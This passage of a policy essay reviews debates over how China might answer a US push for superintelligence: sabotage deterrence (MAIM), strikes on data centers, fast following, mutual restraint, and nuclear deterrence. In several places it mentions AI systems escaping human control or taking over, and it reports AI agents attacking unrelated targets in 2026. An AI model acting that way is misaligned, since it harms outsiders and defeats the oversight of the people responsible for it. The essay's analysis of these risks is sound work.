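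These replies work best if the project is in one place. The United States has several leading AI companies with many large sites. If China disabled one company's largest data center, its American competitors would carry on. To set the whole country back by six months, China might have to hit several companies at once, and an attack that broad is near the top of the escalation ladder. A quiet cyber campaign could reach many sites without explosions, but the more sites it touched, the more likely someone would notice. MAIM is easier to imagine against the single national project that *Superintelligence Strategy* criticizes than against the existing industry.

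Even a reliable threat of sabotage might not deter the leader. Rehman and his colleagues observe that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so the leader may feel that it has little to lose by trying. Abecassis similarly doubts that sabotage would do enough harm to deter a determined racer. As an illustration, suppose that superintelligence is worth ten times what the project costs, that the project will succeed if nobody interferes, and that sabotage destroys only the project. Racing is then worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 90% chance of working. If successful sabotage also imposed a penalty equal to the value of superintelligence, a 45% chance would be enough to deter.

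A heavier penalty is therefore another possible repair. But a penalty as large as the value of superintelligence would be enormous, and a rival could probably impose it only by attacking targets other than AI, at the top of the escalation ladder. This would make the threat more frightening but less credible, because the rival would risk its own destruction by carrying it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a determined racer. The threat would force the racer to spend money on protection and might steer it toward safer methods than a recursion. If it pressed on anyway, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile and could consider "sober next steps". They doubt that any state would go that far if it faced such a response. But this claim is much more modest than deterrence, since it describes only a campaign to slow the leader down. If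 that campaign failed, the next steps would presumably include war.

They also see the standoff as a temporary measure for "some years" until the powers can verify each other's restraint. Delaney agrees that it probably would not last without such verification, because each side would be tempted to secretly build superintelligence first.

Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China does. It has little hope of competing in AI, so it would lose less from a fight that damaged everyone's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in this position might even prefer a preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their best models. China can be a fast follower, which Delaney counts among the reasons it might not attack. If China can stay seven months behind by copying, it has a good reason to wait. Cutting it off from American chips and models would weaken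 that reason, so the export controls that Amodei wants in order to lengthen the lead could also make sabotage more attractive.

### Data centers as targets

Delaney counts it against MAIM that physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behavior. In March 2026, however, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as part of its conflict with the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that where to build the most advanced AI infrastructure is becoming a strategic decision as well as a commercial one.

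The Iranian strikes show that a state already in conflict will treat an American company's data centers as targets, even in other countries. They are weaker evidence for MAIM, which requires a state at peace to attack a nuclear power's most valuable projects, probably on that power's soil, because of what those projects might become.

American analysts have also considered the reverse case, in which the United States would be the saboteur. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that Washington run an exercise to work out "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration. The executive summary does not mention military strikes, but it advises Washington to open diplomatic channels with China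 on AI and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China gets there first.

The strikes appear in the body of the report. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's remark that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also suggests there that a state that had fallen behind could use infiltration or cyberattacks, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether such measures were justified.

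Stokes wants the government to study and prepare for military strikes as one possible response, but he does not say that it should carry them out. Much of the coverage missed this distinction. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributes an outright call for bombing to him. An AI-generated entry in an OECD database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, makes a similar leap. The kind of exercise he recommends would not be unusual. By 2025, RAND was already running simulations of AGI crises in which participants advised an imaginary American government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one set of them.

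Still, publishing plans for an attack can have real consequences, because the target can read them. The United States would also find this kind of sabotage easier than China would, because China has far less computing power to lose. If the two countries traded attacks on data centers, China would probably run out first. The threat in MAIM is therefore not equally mutual, which gives China another reason to hesitate before striking first.

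CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and warns that it might emerge gradually and out of sight. Both are reasons for caution for a saboteur on either side. An American president, for example, could have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power without knowing whether it had reached AGI or whether reaching it would matter.

Reactions in Chinese were angry. 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese-language news site, acknowledges that a think tank does not speak for the American government, but says that open discussion of such strikes poisons the atmosphere. Hu Xijin, former editor of the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, went much further. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) reports his view that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data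 centers in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States. He called nuclear weapons China's final card and urged the country to keep strengthening its arsenal. He also said that he did not want war, and that only the prospect of terrible consequences would prevent an attack.

Hu was writing as a commentator, and his article does not establish what Beijing would do. But it bears on Delaney's estimate of a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Hu did not suggest that China should respond to the loss of its data centers by limiting its AI and opening negotiations. If Americans reacted to a Chinese strike as he reacted to the mere idea of an American one, Delaney's estimate would be too high. A covert cyberattack would probably cause less outrage, but it might fail to delay the victim by six months.

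## The view that a rival would neither submit nor attack

China could also resist American dominance without attacking. It could copy American advances as they appeared, keep nuclear forces strong enough to make coercion dangerous, and wait for the American lead to shrink. By waiting, it would avoid a war with a nuclear power over a technology that may prove less decisive than Americans expect. Some authors support this view by explaining why China might prefer to follow, while others argue that sabotage would fail or that both countries could make it pointless.

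### Following on purpose

Karl Mueller of RAND describes this strategy in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first because they expect China to be better at applying it. An attack on American laboratories would then damage the work China was copying, so espionage would serve China better. Mueller adds that Beijing might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. That doubt would make Beijing less afraid of a deliberate American bid for dominance but more afraid of an accident.

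A fast follower learns from the leader which methods work, without having to try the ones that fail. It can also put more of its effort into using AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national strategy. On this view, a country that isn't first to develop advanced AI may still pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes.

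Following the American lead protects China only if it can copy an advance before the United States turns that advance into power China cannot resist. If copying takes seven months, China is safe when the United States needs five years to do this, but too late when it needs three months. China's nuclear forces give it more time, because the United States would have to overcome them too.

The falling cost of AI capabilities favors the follower. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models how, as a capability gets cheaper, steadily more actors find it worth acquiring. Export controls and limits on cloud access raise the cost again, but they delay the spread only for a limited time. A patient rival could wait out the delay, unless the United States did something decisive in the meantime.

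### What drives a preventive attack

This view also requires China's leaders to think waiting is better than attacking. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND study of how rapid progress toward AGI would affect international stability, examines when they would not. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, summarizes the study's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

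A rival's choice depends partly on how quickly it expects AI to shift the balance of power. If AI spreads slowly through a country's economy and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight. If AI can improve itself and quickly change the military balance, waiting becomes more dangerous for that state.

A rival is also more tempted to attack when force is more likely to work, such as when AGI depends on a few enormous data centers rather than many well-protected ones. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers."

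Attacking also carries risks, which for China include American retaliation and possibly nuclear war. The risks and the resources needed vary widely with the method. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would need very little money or manpower, so a state might try them even with a small chance of success. A missile strike would be much riskier.

The last variable is whether leaders think conflict is inevitable, including conflict over a stronger rival's intolerable demands. Chinese leaders can wait if they expect the United States to leave China alone, but they have less to lose by fighting early if they expect an ultimatum. Official American talk of dominance encourages them to expect one.

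Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is more likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. They still consider war unlikely in absolute terms.

A rough calculation shows how much these beliefs could matter. Suppose Beijing sees a 20% chance that an American superintelligence would lead to China's subjugation, and thinks an attack would halve that chance, removing ten percentage points of risk. If Beijing considers nuclear war and subjugation equally bad, attacking makes sense only if it carries less than a 10% chance of nuclear war. If someone then convinced Beijing that the chance of subjugation was 80%, the same attack would remove 40 points, and Beijing could rationally accept almost a 40% chance of nuclear war. But if American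 data centers were so resilient that an attack removed only a tenth of the danger, the acceptable risk would fall to 8%.

This creates what Clark describes as a trap for anyone who wants governments to take superintelligence seriously. Advisers can tell leaders how powerful AI may become, which could make an attack more likely, or they can keep quiet and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives. Predd and colleagues ran RAND crisis exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the American government's usual procedures. The exercises do not prove that the belief caused the aggression, since people who already favor forceful policies may be more inclined to believe in such an advantage.

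Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor remedy, because they would have little reason to fund safety research or negotiate limits, and they might first understand the stakes in the middle of a crisis. A better approach is for advisers to say that AI will be extremely powerful but dispute that the first country to build it would stay ahead for good, since the danger comes from holding both beliefs together. Only advisers who doubt the lasting advantage can honestly say this, so Aschenbrenner, for example, could not.

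Burdette and Demelash also think a preventive war is relatively more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. If the United States gets to AGI first, it is therefore the likelier attacker, and China could be attacked even if it chose not to start a war. The danger would be greatest when China's copying was about to succeed. A prudent follower would want its data centers protected and its nuclear forces ready before then.

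### Why sabotage might fail

China has less reason to attack if an attack would probably not work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. This is the same Delaney who later put numbers on China's choices. They start by questioning whether the leader would become dominant at all. AI may keep improving at a pace that rivals can absorb, China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and a state could protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate even if it was behind in AI. They then list seven conditions behind nuclear deterrence and compare each one with AI:

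| Nuclear deterrence | AI and sabotage |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear trigger for retaliation | Progress comes in small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response |
| States can see an attack coming | Hidden or scattered data centers may conceal progress, and outsiders may misjudge a system's abilities |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
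| The victim can still retaliate | Nobody knows whether it could do so after an AI attack |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Developers could rebuild a damaged project or move it |
| The weapons are hard to lose control of | AI systems might escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet operate by the rules of MAIM |

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that China could make its threats credible. Even hacking a data center could be very dangerous, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. For MAIM to work, governments would also have to stop seeing AI training as normal and start treating it as close to an act of war.

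The comparison is less convincing on attribution. Under MAIM, a bid for dominance provokes the response, and the owner of a giant data center is usually obvious. The sabotage would be hard to trace, which makes MAIM less stable but may make sabotage more common, because a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous has less to fear.

The RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr adds the objection that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, as Mazarr summarizes it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to block the attack, so each side would feel pressure to act early. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear "a hair-trigger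 balance of AI terror" in which each government studies the other's laboratories with near paranoia.

These arguments weigh heavily against a large attack but less against quiet hacking, which takes few resources and may be worth trying even if it usually fails. The same fear that makes the balance unstable could push a nervous government to attack despite these arguments. The line between following and sabotage may not be sharp. A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, says that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage because it also reduces the leader's advantage.

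### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, rests on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant system would need years to turn some of its ideas into results, since scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the goods. If so, no single moment would give one country absolute power or give its rival a clear reason to strike.

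His strategy has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and show restraint in how they use new abilities.
- The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI programs and on signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
- It makes its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disrupt, by dispersing and protecting data centers, strengthening cybersecurity, and preparing essential services to run in a degraded state.

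Mazarr considers the fourth part the most important. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. In his account, nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other could always retaliate. MAIM would instead institutionalize the first strike. He wants each country to be confident that it could survive an attack, even one that relied on superintelligence, and still respond.

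The promises would be the weakest part, and Mazarr partly concedes this when he says the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. The investment could also undermine the reassurance. If both governments are trying not to fall behind and neither knows exactly where the other stands, each may keep speeding up for defensive reasons. Resilience is more dependable because it requires less trust. Beijing can protect its own power grid, for example, whether or not it believes an American president.

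The gradual path would still be dangerous. Mazarr expects a series of separate shocks, such as an AI model causing harm without anyone telling it to, or someone trying to make a lethal pathogen. The attacks by OpenAI's agents on unrelated targets in the summer of 2026 fit that description. They harmed outsiders without giving any country power over another, and threats between governments would have done little to prevent them.

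In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making resilience the main goal of American policy. In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and remain able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to do something similar during the transition to AGI, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterward, not to win the race or slow it down.

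They address the leading country, but the approach may suit the one behind even better. If China could survive a period of American superiority with its government, economy and nuclear forces intact, it would have time to copy the technology. But resilience reassures a rival only if it covers more than data centers. If the United States hardened its laboratories while China remained vulnerable to what they produced, sabotage would be harder and American dominance more likely. Beijing would then see American defenses as preparation for a bid for dominance that it could no longer stop, so the security dilemma would remain.

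### Could faster progress bring stability?

Sarah Kreps, whose chapter appears alongside Mueller's in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, thinks the long wait for AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. During that wait, governments know something important is coming but cannot tell what their rivals have built or intend to do, so they assume the worst and may strike or escalate by mistake. Faster progress would shorten this period, provided rivals could see enough of each other's work.

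Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other outward signs of ability, and she does not ask governments to publish their models. AGI could then help manage crises by forecasting, for example, how a rival would respond to a blockade or sanctions. Governments and companies could run separate forecasting systems with shared testing rules, so no country would have to hand over its technology. If rivals' forecasts agreed even partly on where a crisis was heading, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

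Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But those crises happened after the atomic bomb arrived, and the first Soviet test in 1949 did not end the uncertainty either. The example supports her claim that ambiguity is dangerous but weakens her claim that a new technology's arrival removes it.

Uncertainty can also restrain leaders. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that not knowing what AGI will do could increase the pressure to attack, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they are unsure how large or near the danger is. If China became certain that it was about to lose everything, it would have one less reason to hesitate.

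Speed and openness may also work against each other. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the pace of change will make international crises likely. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secretive could put itself at a disadvantage. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, the ambiguous period is already short and speeding up would gain little. More openness would still help, and it doesn't require going faster.

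### If copying is too slow

Following would fail if American AI improved much faster than China could reproduce it. Hendrycks and Khoja raise this objection in AI Frontiers, in reply to Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about a decisive lead. They point to the possibility of an intelligence recursion. A steady gap in ordinary times is a poor guide to the gap during a recursion, when the same seven months could leave China far behind.

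Theft would help China up to a point. If abilities doubled every month, a seven-month lag would leave American systems 128 times as capable as China's. If Chinese spies took each new American model two months after completion, American systems would be only four times as capable. But the spies would have to keep succeeding while the laboratories used ever better AI to keep them out, and China would still have fewer chips to run the stolen models on.

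An early lead might also reinforce itself. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) gives a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing advantages, and warns that AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that make an early lead decisive. If American income from AI paid for more chips, and those chips produced better AI and more income, China could copy every model and still fall further behind economically.

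Those who expect China to adapt can answer this, but their answer depends on how quickly the leader could turn better AI into power, rather than on how quickly China could copy it. The factories and laboratory tests that Mazarr discusses would still take time, however capable the software became. The protected nuclear forces that Wildeford and Delaney discuss would still make coercion dangerous, so China could be far behind in AI for a year or two without having to obey.

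The claim that turning AGI into power would take years is most plausible for weapons that someone has to build. Mueller lists four kinds of power that enthusiasts expect from AGI: irresistible military and cyber weapons, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate a rival's politics. A missile shield and an industrial boom need factories, but cyberattacks and political manipulation need far fewer physical goods. AGI might produce those capabilities within weeks, and a follower that had counted on having years would be vulnerable.

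China could also follow for now and turn to sabotage later if an intelligence explosion began. Delaney observes that a very slow takeoff might never give the United States a decisive lead, while a sudden jump could catch China unawares. A takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, so the expectation that it will not attack is least secure in that case. If the takeoff were sudden, China might not attack, but only because it had already lost.

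A cautious follower would prepare for the middle range. While it continued to copy American models, it might hide malicious code in American data centers without having decided to use it. If American investigators found the code, they would have trouble telling whether it was a precaution or the start of an attack.

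## The view that both powers should hold back

Submission, sabotage and fast following are all ways for China to respond once the United States has set out to build superintelligence, but another group of writers thinks neither country should try to build it. They argue that even a selfish government would prefer that nobody built it, if that government understood the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most rigorous version of this argument. Corin Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Gideon Futerman at the University of Oxford. The title refers to the American Manhattan Project for AI that *Superintelligence Strategy* also opposes.

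### How the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman take their two premises from the people they disagree with. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman ask what someone who believes both premises, as Aschenbrenner seems to, should expect from a race, but they do not defend either premise.

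The first premise is more demanding than it looks. The advantage would have to arrive quickly, because rivals could match a gradual gain or interfere before it became decisive. It would also have to neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent, since a country that can still destroy American cities is not at America's mercy.

But a project that could cancel China's deterrent threatens China's survival, so a China that fits the second premise would consider attacking it. (The paper calls such an attack preemptive, though by the usual definition it would be preventive.) China might try a cyberattack or a limited missile strike and bet that Washington would not respond with all-out nuclear war. The paper considers and rejects three ways for the United States to race without running this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to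 race against. The United States might hide the project, but its electricity use, its construction sites and the movements of its researchers would reveal it. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead that let it take time for safety.

If the United States avoids a war, it still has to control what it has built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is to lose control, but they argue that the first premise makes such a failure worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system that can defeat any army can also defeat the American one. It would be more likely because, if the advantage has to come from a sudden jump in ability, the developers will have little time to replace control methods that worked only on weaker systems.

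The last danger is that a coup would become much easier, even if the system obeys. Whoever commands it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army that the country would have over its rivals. The project could then destroy the democracy that its supporters wanted to protect.

This last danger is the weakest basis for predicting what governments will do. The argument treats each state as a single actor, but a leader who expects to be in command may see concentrated power as a reason to race. The argument also has less force in Beijing, because China has no liberal democracy to lose, though Xi Jinping might still fear whichever laboratory or general ran the system.

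The argument also does not apply to everyone who wants an American lead. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage, which need not include such a race. The argument applies to Aschenbrenner, who accepts both of its premises. It applies only partly to Anthropic's picture of a long contest with no definite end, because the lead in that picture falls short of dominance.

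### When the dangers are moderate

Katzke and Futerman believe the dangers are extreme, but say their analysis holds "even if this is only a mild preference" for avoiding superintelligence. That is true if each side is sure the other will hold back. Suppose war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home each have a 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is then about 14%. A state that cared only about survival, and knew its rival had stopped, would have no reason to accept that risk, or even a risk of 1%.

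A state that doubts its rival will hold back may decide to build superintelligence itself. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds and a 20% chance that China will build if it does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds, knowing that it might destroy humanity. Restraint makes sense for such a state only if the chance that the rival will cheat is smaller than the danger of building. An agreement could survive a 10% chance that China will cheat if the combined danger is 14%, but not if it is 5%.

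AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, points out that the worse a race would be, the more states can tolerate imperfect inspections. If a race would be only moderately dangerous, inspections would have to be very good. These calculations somewhat understate the case for restraint because they assume that the United States would remove the danger from China by building superintelligence first, when it might instead provoke China or lose the race.

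States may also want more than survival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and calculates how bad the catastrophe must be before a pause is worthwhile. In one of its cases, two evenly matched powers compete for everything, and a country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If a safe victory is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0, the paper's formulas imply that a country should pause alongside its rival only if it rates catastrophe at about −1.6 or worse. It should pause while its rival races only if it rates catastrophe at about −8.9 or worse. A government that thought extinction no worse than subjugation would therefore race whether or not its rival paused.

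So when the risks are moderate, a lot depends on how much worse than defeat a government considers extinction. People have held very different views on this. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it might burn up the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expressed the opposite priority, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race would think the same way.

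The same formulas suggest that the follower is harder to persuade than the leader. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both sides pause, it should join a pause as long as it thinks catastrophe is even slightly worse than defeat. The follower should join only if it rates catastrophe at about −3.1 or worse. The thresholds differ because a pause in the model only delays the contest, and the leader usually wins in the end. Katzke and Futerman have in mind an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence, which would be a much better deal for Beijing than an agreement to build it slowly with the current leader still ahead.

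### Would the winner dominate?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also begin by granting most of what supporters of the race believe, but later challenge the claim that the winner would dominate. They write about AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.

They list five ways a race could end in catastrophe. AI systems with the wrong goals might take over, or people might misuse systems that obey them. A rival might start a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions might add up to a collapse, or competition might push people to gradually hand over power to AI. Technical work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their designers or users intend, directly addresses only the first. The others require laws, treaties and institutions, which better AI cannot speed up at will.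 A lead used only for technical research would leave most of these dangers unaddressed.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this may be right, but point out that if a race doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities also do little good if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

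Their doubts about dominance start from the idea that AI improves in many steps, and that perhaps no single step lets a country command a rival one step behind. If dominance requires being at level 30 while the rival is at level 15, a country has to get very far ahead and stay there. Theft makes that difficult. On a five-level scale of security, where the fifth level would keep out the most capable states, AI companies were at about the second or third when the paper appeared. Sabotage could also hold the leader back. An intelligence explosion might open a large enough gap, but developers are also most likely to lose control during one, and then no government would have the advantage.

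These doubts weaken the case for racing, but also part of the case against it. If the winner would not dominate, China has less reason to attack, and a system that escaped control might be less deadly. The two papers fit together best as a dilemma, in which the race is extremely dangerous if superintelligence brings dominance and not worth its risks if it does not.

The dilemma omits a middle case, in which AI brings large military and economic benefits without dominance and the dangers are real but moderate. A government might reasonably race for those benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this case aside because they define a race as the pursuit of a decisive advantage, but most officials may think it describes the world they live in.

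### Being overtaken, starting a war, losing control

In October 2026, Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations, and the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warned in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States could be overtaken, trigger a war, or lose control of AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races. Rendall and his coauthors think China is not obviously racing yet, so if the United States starts a race, it might create the competitor that beats it.

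They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that the race would lead to a preventive attack. They share Wildeford and Delaney's doubts that an attack would work, and add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a visible intelligence explosion would make an attack more likely. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

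A race could also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One of them might not know that hackers had already compromised its forces. Governments might also hand launch decisions to machines to save time; the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. These dangers would remain even if superintelligence did not bring dominance, and they also apply in the middle case.

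Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety assumes the leading government would want to use it that way. They see little sign of this in the Trump administration. They also agree with Katzke and Futerman that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States.

### If only one side stops

The most serious objection to this view is that if the United States stops and China does not, the less careful country may build superintelligence first. This concern is behind Amodei's rule that American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead.

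None of these authors asks one country to halt alone. Katzke and Futerman defend only mutual restraint, and say that if one side races, the other should too. In AI Frontiers, they urge Trump to "force China to the negotiating table". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) likewise finds that both countries benefit if both hold back, but that a country holding back alone is exposed. Each would still be tempted to advance in secret, so an agreement lasts only as long as the other side has time to respond, and the leader has less time when the follower is close behind.

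Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further toward unilateral restraint. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. They argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a country should refrain, seek cooperation and perhaps consider deterrence. Refraining, as they use the word, means not making speed the main aim of AI policy, which falls far short of halting development. But American caution might also tempt China to race. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which a leader pauses and the follower takes the chance to overtake.

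*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) comes closest to making a case for stopping alone. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this is a poor reason to join them. The analogy is a good answer to the claim that having competitors proves racing is worthwhile. It is less helpful to a country deciding whether to stop alone, because soldiers in a neighbor's horse threaten mainly the neighbor, whereas a superintelligence that escaped in China would threaten the United States too.

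Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States could meet part of the objection on its own by researching ways to control AI and sharing the results with everyone, including China. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of a bomb. Shared research would make a less careful rival somewhat safer, provided the rival took the time to apply it. It might also help that rival build more useful systems, since an AI that reliably follows instructions is a better product and a better weapon.

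A different kind of unilateral restraint would let development continue. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, for example by writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules its models follow. Patell and Guest admit that the commitment problem would make such a promise hard to believe. But China may also doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that Washington would use it to destroy China, so modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. This reassurance would not reduce the risk of losing control of the AI itself.

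China has less to offer on its own. The United States can slow down for some months and still be ahead, and it can promise not to abuse a power it may be the first to have. If China slowed down while American companies continued, it would immediately fall further behind. Beijing therefore has little reason to move first, even if its leaders accept the whole argument.

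## Whether superintelligence could overcome a nuclear-armed rival

Much of the disagreement about how China would respond comes from disagreement about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman assume that it could, while Wildeford and Delaney think a country that is behind in AI could still retaliate. If a lead in AI cannot defeat a deterrent, China has less to fear from the United States and less reason to attack it. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether deterrence survives AGI matters more than who wins the race. They argue that the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and that if it fails, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins.

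### What nuclear weapons protect

Nuclear weapons let a country devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army, which had usually been necessary in earlier wars. Scholars call this change the nuclear revolution. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that the nuclear revolution would survive AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy. Yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its weapons.

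Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

A nuclear deterrent therefore works best for protecting what a country values most. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence. They think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. By the same reasoning, an American lead might greatly reduce China's influence in Asia without giving the United States the power to overthrow the Chinese government. Taiwan is a harder case,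 because China may care enough about it to accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

### How AI could weaken a deterrent

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons before they launched, stop the launch order from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could help with all three, but probably not enough to prevent retaliation.

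Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar is of little use under water, the ocean is vast and noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, including sonar, magnetic detectors, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The defender could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, or keep its boats close to home, as Russia and China generally do. Since one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, missing one could be disastrous for the attacker. Still, at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

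China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks, which are a more promising target for AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and software that narrowed the search would leave a smaller area to attack. However, the countermeasures are cheap and would not require China to match American AI. It could build decoys, hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels and move them under heavy cloud.

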